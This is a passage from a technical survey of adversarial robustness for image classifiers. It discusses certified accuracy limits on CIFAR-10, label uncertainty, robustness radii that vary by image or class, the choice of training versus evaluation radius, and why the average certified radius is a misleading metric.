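where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, a spread of 0.25 and a share of 96% give a radius of about 0.44. That is just enough for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, since the ℓ2 region of radius 0.435 contains the whole ℓ∞ region.

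Certificates from smoothing hold only with high probability, because p is estimated from a finite number of copies. Salman and colleagues capped the chance of wrongly certifying an image at 0.1%. On the full test set of 10,000 images, that allows at most about 10 false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. Their result exceeds the ceiling by 0.71 points, so false certificates are unlikely to explain the excess.

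The size of the test set is a bigger concern. The ceiling applies to average accuracy over the whole distribution, and 68.2% is an estimate of that average from 10,000 random images, with a standard error of about 0.47 points. It exceeds the ceiling by only 1.5 standard errors, and Salman and colleagues picked the best of many networks by its score on these images. Their result is evidence against the ceiling but doesn't refute it on its own.

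Some of Salman and colleagues' networks were also trained on images outside CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun say any extra training data must count as part of the distribution. But their ceiling is meant to cover every possible classifier, and more training data can only help find a good one.

The table compares certified results at this radius. Salman and colleagues list the earlier results by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter and by Yair Carmon and co-authors. A recent result is from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

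| Result | Type of certificate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, one network | Deterministic | 53.9% |
| Wong and Kolter, several networks combined | Deterministic | 63.6% |
| Carmon and co-authors | High probability | 63.8% |
| Salman and colleagues | High probability | 68.2% |
| De Palma | Deterministic | 64.43% |
| Melis and colleagues | Deterministic | 65.08% |

Three of the older results exceeded the 62.84% that Zhang and Sun give as the best by 2023. The deterministic results have improved slowly and remain below 67.49%, but the difficulty of proving robustness could explain this even if there were no ceiling. De Palma trained one network on attacks and used it to help train a second one that was easier to verify. The first scored 73.26% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images tested. The second scored 70.71% under AutoAttack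 and 64.4% on the same certification test, but making it easier to verify lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.23% to 81.55%.

Some later smoothing papers report results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is slightly more demanding than 0.435. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports 55.3% to 61.9% for four methods at one noise level. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report 57.02% for an existing method and 45.27% for their own, which they designed to work well across many radii. These scores are below 67.49%, but that does not support the ceiling, because Salman and colleagues' best score also falls to 63% at this radius.

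Accuracy measured under attack is much higher. Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 73.71% at 8/255, four times the radius. Any network that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255, so this score is consistent with the ceiling only if AutoAttack missed errors around at least 6% of the test images. Huang, Chen and Lin's network scores 91.74% under AutoAttack at 2/255, which is consistent with the ceiling only if the attack missed errors around at least 24% of the images. Attacks overestimate robustness, so neither score disproves the ceiling, but a standard set of attacks seems unlikely to overestimate it by 24 percentage points.

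### How uncertain the labels are

Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, to show that CIFAR-10 labels are uncertain. To build it, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) asked 2,571 people recruited online to choose among the ten classes, with no time limit. Each person labelled 200 images, which gave 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. According to Zhang and Sun, more than a third of the images received more than one label.

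Some of this uncertainty is surely real. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree and because it contains images close to the boundary between classes. But a single unusual answer among 51 puts an image in Zhang and Sun's third. If people accidentally clicked a wrong label only 0.8% of the time, about a third of the images would have at least one such answer, even if no image were ambiguous.

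The share of images with any disagreement is also a poor measure of the Bayes error, which depends on the fraction of dissenting answers for each image. If a third of the images each had one dissenting answer in 51, the Bayes error would be only about 0.65%.

Disagreement matters much more under a stricter definition that Zhang and Sun also consider, in which a classifier must match every label that can occur in the region. No classifier can be robust at an image that is usually a cat but occasionally a dog, because it can give only one answer. If a third of the images had uncertain labels, this definition would cap robust accuracy at two thirds, even if the uncertainty were slight. The definition is almost impossible to meet on Moons, where every point could belong to either class, and the certified network's score there falls from 84.24% to less than one in ten million.

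Under the usual definition, the robust error can't be lower than the ordinary Bayes error at any radius, because the region always includes the original image. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives a similar limit for classifiers that need to be right only on most of each region.

Zhang and Sun estimate that the ordinary Bayes error of their two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), is between 3.1% and 5.2%. If they are right, uncertain labels limit robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 95% to 97%. The Bayes error after blurring might justify a lower limit, but Zhang and Sun don't report it for images, and calculating it would again require a reliable estimate of how CIFAR-10 images are distributed.

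## Using one radius for all inputs or a different one for each

A robustness test usually applies one radius to a whole dataset, so the images closest to another class limit the radius for all the others. In CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance from an image to its nearest neighbour of another class is more than twice the smallest such distance. Several groups have therefore let the size of the region vary between images or classes. The natural limit for each image would be the size of the smallest change that alters its correct label, but nobody can calculate that for photographs, so every method uses a substitute.

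### Three images with different limits

Suppose three images, all far from one another, have label-change distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. One classifier labels every image as people do. A second does the same except for one image at distance 0.3 from the third, which people put in the same class as the third but the classifier does not. The table gives the number of regions in which each classifier passes the usual test.

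| Radius | Classifier that agrees with people | Classifier with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 for all three | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 for all three | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 for all three | 1 | 0 |
| 0.09, 0.45 and 0.9 | 3 | 2 |

With a single radius of 0.09 for all images, the test misses the mistake. Increasing the radius to 0.4 exposes the mistake but also makes the perfect classifier fail, because the region around the first image then contains an image of another class. Setting each image's radius to 90% of its label-change distance catches the mistake without penalising correct answers.

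### Stopping where another example is closer

Kim and colleagues keep a maximum radius ε but cut each region off where another example becomes closer than the central one. The inputs closer to x than to any other example form its Voronoi cell, Vor(x), so the Voronoi-epsilon region is

R(x) = Vor(x) ∩ B(x, ε).

In the earlier example with an A at 0 and a B at 1, no classifier could be right throughout both regions at a radius of 1.1. The Voronoi-epsilon regions at that radius run from −1.1 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 2.1, excluding 0.5 itself, so a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 is right throughout both.

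Examples of the same class also limit the region, but this leaves no gaps. Any input within ε of some example is also within ε of its nearest example, so unless two examples are equally close, it lies in the nearest example's region and the rule gives it that example's label. Kim and colleagues prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier gets a perfect score on the dataset however large ε is, and that with no limit on ε it is the only classifier that does, apart from ties.

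The method needs only a labelled dataset and a distance measure. For moderate ε, a few nearest neighbours determine each region exactly, and for larger ε they give upper and lower bounds on the score. Kim and colleagues support the method with proofs and a two-dimensional illustration but do not test it on images.

Cutting the regions off prevents them from overlapping, but the label can still change within a region. If people switch from A to B at 0.3, the region around 0 still requires the answer A from 0.3 to 0.5.

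### Following the most accurate classifier

Two definitions from 2021 use the distribution of inputs instead of a collected sample. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the chance that an input belongs to class B equals the input's value. The most accurate classifier then switches from A to B at 0.5. The two definitions give different regions around the input 0.8.

For the input 0.8, the region defined in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) contains every point that is closer to 0.8 than to any input where A is at least as likely as B. This is every point above 0.65, so the region extends halfway to the other class and has no limit in the opposite direction.

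In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) use the largest ball around 0.8 in which the most accurate classifier gives every point the same label. This ball runs from 0.5 to 1.1. A classifier passes if it labels 0.8 correctly and gives the same label throughout the ball.

Under either definition, robustness does not reduce accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that enlarging all of their regions at once would reduce accuracy, although it may be possible to enlarge some of them without doing so.

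Both definitions require the true distribution, which is unknown for images. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that some simple methods approach the ideal as the amount of data grows. One is a vote among the k nearest examples, if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. A smaller k can give high accuracy but not robustness. Labels are partly random, so a few misleading neighbours anywhere in a region can produce a wrong answer there.

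Chowdhury and Urner offer a version for collected data. If ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label, the radius is

ε(x) = c × ρ(x),

where c is a constant that the tester chooses. If c is at most 1/2, regions with different labels never overlap.

They show the benefit of using different radii with an example of four points. On the left, the two classes have one point each, at heights 0.9 and 1.1. On the right, they have one point each at heights 0.9 and 2. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is robust at all four points if every point has a radius of 0.1, even though it is needlessly close to the lower point on the right. With c = 1/2, that point gets a radius of 0.55, so the horizontal boundary is no longer robust there. A boundary that bends upwards on the right can be robust at all four points.

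Their paper also gives a rule for choosing a single radius, which is that only a small share of inputs, say 1%, should lie within that distance of the most accurate classifier's boundary. The most accurate classifier then has a robust error within one percentage point of the minimum, and the most robust classifier has an ordinary error within one point of the Bayes error. In the worst case, a slightly larger radius makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

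### Nearest examples as a guide for images

Chowdhury and Urner's rule gives radii that are too large for some images when applied to the pixel distances that Yang and colleagues measured. With c = 1/2, every CIFAR-10 training image would get an ℓ∞ radius of at least 27/255, and the average would be about 61/255. Yet Bartoldson's team found images that no longer belonged to their original class at 8/255. On MNIST, every radius would be at least 0.37, although people saw a different digit in some images at 0.3.

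A smaller c would shrink all these radii, but the data don't show how small it should be. The data are also little help in deciding which CIFAR-10 images should have a larger radius, since Yang and colleagues' random-label check showed that shuffling the labels would barely change the average radius.

*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The classifier was robust at every training image, both within a radius of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and within a radius of 1.74 in ℓ2. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was only 75.1%, compared with 50% for guessing and 95.2% for networks trained with TRADES, a common method for making networks robust.

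A classifier can therefore get a perfect Voronoi-epsilon score on the training images and still misclassify a quarter of new photographs. The results under attack were more mixed. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 58.8% on test images, against 73.4% for TRADES networks tuned separately for each pair. With ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, a type those networks had not trained on, it scored 53.0% against their 27.9%. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend classifying images by comparing pixels, but they think nearest neighbours might work well with better features.

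Radii based on nearest examples also change when the dataset does. In the earlier example, with an A at 0, a B at 1 and c = 1/2, each point has a radius of 0.5. If someone adds a B at 0.4, the radius around the A falls to 0.2. A classifier whose only mistake near the A is at −0.3 would have failed the test around that point before, but now passes, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A single duplicate with the wrong label reduces a radius to zero, as it would for the SVHN image that is labelled as both a 1 and a 5.

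If the added labels are correct, the smaller radius is usually better, because the old one overestimated the gap between the classes. For a benchmark, however, the organisers would have to freeze the dataset and publish the radii.

### Clusters with a single label

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, centre regions on groups of similar examples instead of on individual ones. Their method has five steps:

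1. Divide the labelled data into as many clusters as there are classes, using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
2. Divide any cluster that contains several labels again, and repeat until every cluster has one label.
3. Centre a region on the average of each cluster's members. Its radius is their average distance from that centre, because the outer edge of a cluster may contain inputs of another class.
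4. Rank the clusters by density, meaning the number of members divided by the radius, and keep the densest.
5. Use a verifier to check, for each wrong label in turn, whether the network ever scores it at least as high as the right one.

The method needs labelled data, a suitable distance and someone to judge the counterexamples. Checking each wrong label separately allows partial guarantees, such as a proof that a network never classifies a green traffic light as red.

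Gopinath and colleagues tried it on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network receives five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. About 2.7 million labelled inputs formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member. The verifier spent up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest and proved 18 of them safe against every wrong label. For 9 others it ruled out some wrong labels before running out of time, and for 3 it reached no result. It found counterexamples in 6. (The published counts leave 4 clusters unexplained.)

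System experts then asked for counterexamples in which three of the five inputs kept typical values. These existed in 4 of the 6 clusters. The experts confirmed that the counterexamples were mistakes but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

Gopinath and colleagues built these clusters with ℓ2 distances, but their verifier could handle only ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. The proofs therefore cover a smaller region inside the ℓ2 region of the same radius, with only about 5% of its volume when there are five inputs.

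On MNIST, the data formed 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with only one. A cluster of one has an average distance of zero, so those 3,029 images get no region. Among the 10 densest clusters, the verifier found counterexamples for every wrong label in eight and for all but one wrong label in the other two.

Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a region can also contain inputs whose true label differs from the cluster's, if the data are not representative. If the network wrongly gives those inputs the cluster's label, the verifier reports the region as safe.

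### The network's own margin during training

A network can also determine the radii as it trains. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. They show a training image of a bird whose region contains pictures of deer that are not in the training set.

Their method starts with a warm-up, usually 10 passes through the CIFAR data, in which every image has the same radius. Without the warm-up, the untrained network would fail almost everywhere and the radii would quickly shrink. After it, the method attacks each image at slightly more than its last radius. If the network still answers correctly, the radius grows by one step. If the attack succeeds there but fails at the old radius, the radius stays the same. If both attacks succeed, the radius shrinks by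 one step. The method averages each new radius with the previous one to smooth the changes.

The method needs only the network and an attack, not a measurement of the classes. The table compares it with training at a fixed radius of 8/255. Both kinds of network were tested with the same 1,000-step attack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Training radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
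|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | Fixed | 83.2% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | Per image | 87.3% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | Fixed | 86.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | Per image | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, larger | Fixed | 59.6% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-100, larger | Per image | 68.8% | 24.4% |

When Balaji and colleagues trained networks with a different radius for each image, ordinary accuracy rose by 4 to 9 percentage points and robustness changed little. They also trained networks at fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255, and none of these combined accuracy and robustness as well.

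On ImageNet, the result depended on the size of the attack. These figures are for the largest network, with each attack targeting a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Attack radius | Trained at a fixed 16/255 | Trained with a radius per image |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.3% | 67.4% |
| 4/255 | 56.8% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 54.8% | 59.3% |
| 12/255 | 49.9% | 45.0% |
| 16/255 | 40.4% | 27.9% |

The gain at 4/255 is less impressive than it looks because the baseline network was trained at four times that radius. A network trained at a fixed radius of 4/255 would have been a fairer comparison.

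A more basic problem is that a radius may be small either because the image is ambiguous or because the network is weak there. In the three-image example, the third image keeps its label up to 1.0, but the flawed classifier fails at 0.3. A radius based on that classifier's margin would fall below 0.3, so the test would miss the mistake. Balaji and colleagues avoid this when they evaluate by testing every image at the same radii. In training, though, their rule makes the task easier wherever the network is weak, which may partly explain the loss at 16/255.

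They report that images with small radii, unlike images with large radii, tend to look ambiguous and visibly change class at 16/255. Their evidence is a selection of pictures, so it doesn't show how many small radii come from weaknesses in the network.

Some verification tools calculate the same kind of margin for a trained network. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a variant of DeepSafe in which the verifier looks for the radius around a cluster's centre within which the network's answer stays the same. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, let the allowed change differ from pixel to pixel and expand the region until it reaches inputs that the network classifies differently. Their regions were on average 5.1 times as wide as those from earlier methods. Such regions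 show where a network is stable, but they can't serve as a standard for where it should be.

### A different radius for each class

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, vary the training radius by class to help with unbalanced data. A network that sees few examples of a class tends to favour the common classes, so they give rare classes larger regions. If the most common class has K_y times as many examples as class y, the radius for y is

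ε_y = ε × [(1 − α) + α × √(log K_y) / M],

where M is the average of √(log K_y) over the training data and α sets how much the radii differ. The average radius over all training images is always ε.

If two classes make up 90% and 10% of the data, the average radius is 8/255 and α = 0.1, the common class gets a radius of 7.2/255 and the rare one 15.2/255. The rule uses only the number of examples in each class, not how close the classes are, so it can give the largest radius to a class whose images change label most easily.

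Zhang and colleagues combined this rule with a gradual increase in all the radii at the start of training. They tested the combination on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 50 times as many training images as its rarest. Adding it to six existing training methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The best result rose from 34.6% to 37.5%. All the tests used a radius of 8/255 for every class, so the gains don't come from easier scoring, but they don't show that the class radii used in training define valid regions.

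### A different noise level for each image

In randomized smoothing, the amount of noise, σ, limits the ℓ2 radius a certificate can cover. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image and a 0.1% chance of error, the limit is about 3.2σ, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. For σ = 0.25, the limit is about 0.8. More noise raises the limit but hides more of the image.

Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each image. One smoothed network selects a level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and another classifies the image with that much noise. An attacker might change the selected level as well as the class, so both networks need a certificate. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the chance that it is wrong is at most the sum of the two certificates' error rates. The method has to learn which noise level gives each training image the largest certified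 radius.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The earlier per-image method is Multiscale, which tries several noise levels and keeps the largest that works.

| ℓ2 radius | Fixed 0.25 | Fixed 0.5 | Fixed 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual, same classifier as fixed | Dual, adapted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 76.5% | 68.3% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
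| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 12.7% | 17.8% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 3.1% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first two gains are about 6 percentage points each. Without an attack, their method scores 6 points lower than Multiscale.

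At every radius in the table, at least one fixed noise level beats the dual method when both use the same classifier. After Sun and colleagues adapted the classifier to the selected noise levels, the dual method did better at radii of 1.75 and above, but they had not adapted the fixed-noise classifiers. The dual method gives useful results at both small and large radii with one system, but it takes about 60% more computing time per image.

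On ImageNet, the dual method beat Multiscale at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 (for example, 48.0% against 41.0% at 1.0) but did worse at 2.0, with 17.0% against 25.2%. A fixed noise level of 0.5 beat both methods at the three smaller radii.

Each row of the CIFAR-10 table uses one radius for all images, so the scores are comparable. An image's certified radius depends on the networks and does not measure how far from the image its true label still applies.

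### Comparing scores and facing attackers

Methods that vary the radius in training or the noise in certification can still be compared fairly, because the final test can use one radius for all inputs. Varying the regions used for scoring prevents a fair comparison. For instance, DeepSafe's count of 18 safe clusters out of 40 can't be compared with a count from other data or another clustering. Ranking regions by density also favours those most likely to pass.

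Voronoi-epsilon scores equal ordinary robust accuracy as long as ε is below half the smallest distance between any two examples in the dataset, including examples of the same class. For larger ε, two networks' scores are comparable only if the tester uses the same examples for both. Publishing a radius for each test image would solve this problem for a single benchmark, but a score of 70% on that benchmark would still mean something different from 70% on another.

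Attackers can also ignore the radii. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can deliberately target rare classes, and an attacker can target images with small regions in the same way. In the three-image example, the first image has a radius of 0.09 because one change of 0.1 gives it a new correct label. Other changes of 0.3 may fool the classifier while leaving the correct label intact, but the test doesn't include them. A single radius of 0.09 would leave such changes untested for all three images.

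Part of this gap comes from using balls, whose size depends on the distance to the nearest other class in any direction. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's region around 0.8 stops at 0.65 on one side and continues without limit on the other, so it covers large changes away from the other class. To draw such a region around a photograph, a tester would need to know where the images of every other class lie.

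## Training at the chosen radius and reporting the result

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network robust within a chosen radius. At each step, an attack searches the region around each training image, and the network learns to give the original label to the altered images the attack finds. The size of that region is the training radius, which can differ from the evaluation radius used for the reported score.

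The evaluation radius is part of the claim, because we compute the score by assuming that labels stay the same within it. Engineers can tune the training radius, which is not part of the claim, for the best results at the evaluation radius.

### Why the two radii may differ

Networks are usually less robust on new images than on their training images, and a larger training radius can compensate. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) trained MNIST networks at 0.2 for evaluation at 0.1, and at 0.4 for evaluation at 0.3, to reduce overfitting. But 0.4 exceeds MNIST's half-distance of 0.37, and is large enough that Tramèr and colleagues could turn most digits into others by hand. A score at 0.3 can't show this drawback of the larger training radius.

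Researchers also use the training radius to trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that training at 1.1 and 1.2 times the evaluation radius of 8/255 made networks slightly more robust under standard adversarial training. TRADES, which has its own setting for this trade-off, did not benefit in the same way. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that its best accuracy under attacks of 8/255 came from training at twice that radius, 16/255. The larger region may have helped because the method trains with a one-step attack, which searches the region less thoroughly than a multi-step attack.

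A smaller training radius can also be enough, as Siedel and colleagues found with random noise. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports that after training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, changes that fool the model were harder to find, even at much larger radii.

### The price of a larger radius

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks at four ℓ∞ radii in *SORA*. The table gives their accuracy under the new method (SORA) and two earlier ones, both with no attack and against PGD-10, a ten-step attack.

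| Training radius | SORA, no attack | SORA, attacked | N-FGSM, no attack | N-FGSM, attacked | MultiGrad, no attack | MultiGrad, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 66.9% | 87.4% | 66.4% | 87.6% | 66.5% |
| 8/255 | 79.9% | 48.6% | 79.1% | 48.7% | 80.6% | 43.3% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% | 37.3% | 69.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% | 36.7% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 61.2% | 29.2% | 74.9% | 0.0% |

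All three methods train with one-step attacks to save time, and PGD-10 is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the change in accuracy across radii matters more than the accuracy at any one radius. For SORA, ordinary accuracy fell by 20 percentage points between the smallest and largest radius, and accuracy under attack fell by 40.

Much of the fall in accuracy under attack occurs because the test appears to attack each network at its own training radius, so networks trained at a larger radius face stronger attacks. In another table in the paper, a SORA network trained at 8/255 scores 28.5% under attack at 13/255 and 14.2% at 17/255, which suggests about 18% at 16/255. Training at 16/255 instead therefore raises accuracy under attack at that radius by about 9 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points.

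### What a fall in accuracy can mean

These losses might suggest that 16/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. But a network can lose accuracy at a large radius for several reasons, and the score looks the same in each case:

- **Forced error.** Regions of different classes overlap. The check is to calculate the minimum robust error at that radius.
- **Limited data.** The network is robust on its training images but not on new ones. The check is to compare its robust accuracy on the two sets.
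- **Failed optimisation.** The network isn't robust even on its training images, although another could be. The check is to try a different training method or a larger network at the same radius.

Overlap between classes in the collected CIFAR-10 images forces no error at 16/255, so it did not cause SORA's losses. Overlap could still force error on the full distribution, and only people can tell whether images keep their labels when perturbed within that radius.

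MultiGrad's score of zero at 16/255 is clearly a failure of optimisation, since N-FGSM reached 29.2% with the same data and radius. Teymourian and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but not stronger attacks. MultiGrad's ordinary accuracy was higher at 16/255 than at 12/255, so measuring that alone would not have revealed the problem.

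In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared four established methods, all of which use multi-step attacks, at two training radii. GAMA, in the last column, is another strong attack.

| Method | Training radius | No attack | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
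| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

Training at the larger radius, 16/255, didn't make any method more robust at 8/255, unlike in *Subspace Adversarial Training*. It made TRADES and AWP less robust even at 16/255. Forced error can't explain this, because the same networks did better on the 16/255 test when trained at 8/255.

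### Training that allows for changed labels

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to conflicting labels. In their example, a change of 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but standard training still requires the answer "frog". They argue that a network should ideally agree with people on every attacked image that people can label.

People can't label every attacked image during training, so the method uses substitutes for human labels. It trains in the usual way while the radius grows to 12/255, assuming that attacks within that radius don't change the correct label, though Bartoldson's team later found exceptions at 8/255. From 12/255 to 16/255, it alternates between two kinds of attack.

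One attack looks for images that fool the network but stay close to the original in LPIPS, the learned distance. The network must treat these images like the original. The other is an ordinary attack, which tends to add features of another class when the network is already fairly robust. For these images the training target is a mixture,

α × f(x) + (1 − α) × f(x″),

where f gives the network's probabilities for each class, x is the original, and x″ is an image attacked at a radius at least as large as the maximum training radius. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, α falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives the frog photograph 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives x″ 30% and 60%. The final target is then 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". The network learns to be less certain, but in this example it still has to answer "frog".

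By removing parts of the method, Addepalli and colleagues measured what each one contributes.

| Training up to 16/255 | No attack | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, no allowance for changed labels | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Growing radius, no allowance | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| Growing radius, with both substitutes | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

The full method recovered 8.6 points of ordinary accuracy, but 5.5 of them came from increasing the radius gradually. Much of the lost accuracy was therefore due to the training procedure, not to conflicting labels. The allowance for changed labels added 3 points and lowered the score at 16/255 by about 2 points. This trade-off is reasonable if the additional failures are on images that have changed class, but the evidence for this is mainly a selection of pictures.

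The full method had almost the same ordinary accuracy as AWP trained at 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about one point higher (50.9% against 49.9%). With a larger network, the gain was about two points.

Addepalli and colleagues also observe that low-contrast images tend to change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. They treat 4/255 as the limit for imperceptible changes on SVHN, where many photographs have low contrast, and 8/255 as the limit on CIFAR-10. Contrast might therefore help researchers choose a radius for each image.

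Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, offer another explanation for lost accuracy. They find that adversarial training pushes the boundary between classes further away than necessary in some directions. For example, if an A is at 0 on a line and the radius is 0.4, a boundary at 0.5 is far enough away. If training moves the boundary to 0.9, the network will misclassify any B between 0.5 and 0.9.

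Their method, HAT, counters this by adding deliberately mislabelled examples to the training. In the example on the line, labelling an input at 0.7 as B would pull the boundary back. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, HAT adds these examples through an extra term in the TRADES training objective. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy with no loss of robustness. If excess margin is the cause, the remedy is to improve the training rather than reduce the radius.

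### Reporting a curve

A score at one radius can hide large differences between networks. The next table gives accuracy under PGD-10 for three CIFAR-10 networks from the SORA paper, all trained at 8/255.

| Method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 74.3% | 60.8% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 6.2% |
| SORA | 69.0% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 28.5% | 14.2% |
| TRADES | 69.1% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |

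ATAS is the best of the three at 3/255 and the worst from 5/255 upwards. Anyone who later finds that labels stay correct only up to 3/255, or up to 9/255, can still use the curve to choose a network.

A curve of accuracy against radius can also show that an attack is weak. True robust accuracy never rises as the radius grows, but a network trained on the simplest one-step attack scored 38.2% under that attack at 3/255 and 91.3% at 5/255. The attack must therefore have missed many errors at 5/255. PGD-10 reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero at both radii.

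### The largest verified radius of each input

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimate the largest radius at which a verifier can prove that the network stays correct for each correctly classified input. They report the distribution of these radii instead of a single score. They object that robust accuracy requires choosing a radius in advance and doesn't show how much change each input can withstand. For example, two networks might both be robust at 0.02 on 80% of inputs, but on those inputs one might fail just beyond that radius while the other withstands changes of up to 0.05.

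Their search runs the verifier at several radii at once. A proof of robustness at 0.02 also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at 0.04 rules out every larger one, so the search can stop those runs and focus on radii between 0.02 and 0.04. If the verifier runs out of time or memory, the result is only a lower bound on the robust radius.

The distribution also gives the certified accuracy at every radius. If a network classifies 95% of all inputs correctly, and 80% of those correctly classified inputs have a verified radius of at least 0.02, its certified accuracy at 0.02 is 76%.

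For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Most adversarially trained networks did not follow this pattern, so it cannot safely be used to predict robustness at untested radii. Verification also required too much computation to give reliable distributions for some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

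An image with a small verified radius in one MNIST network usually had a small one in the others too. Images with small radii in many networks may lie close to another class, so they would be good candidates for a human check.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

Work on randomized smoothing often reduces this distribution to its mean, the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. If c(r) is the certified accuracy at radius r, the average is the area under the whole curve:

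average certified radius = ∫₀^∞ c(r) dr.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and no change to those images alters its answer. With 10,000 noisy copies per image and a noise level of σ, each cat image gets the maximum certified radius of about 3.2σ. The average over all images is therefore about 0.32σ, which grows without limit as σ increases.

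Improvements on easy images also raise the average much more than improvements on hard ones. Raising p, the share of noisy copies that get the right answer, from 50% to 60% adds 0.25σ to an image's certified radius, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ. The result also depends on the number of copies. For an image whose copies all get the same answer, going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises the certified radius from about 3.2σ to 3.8σ without any change to the network.

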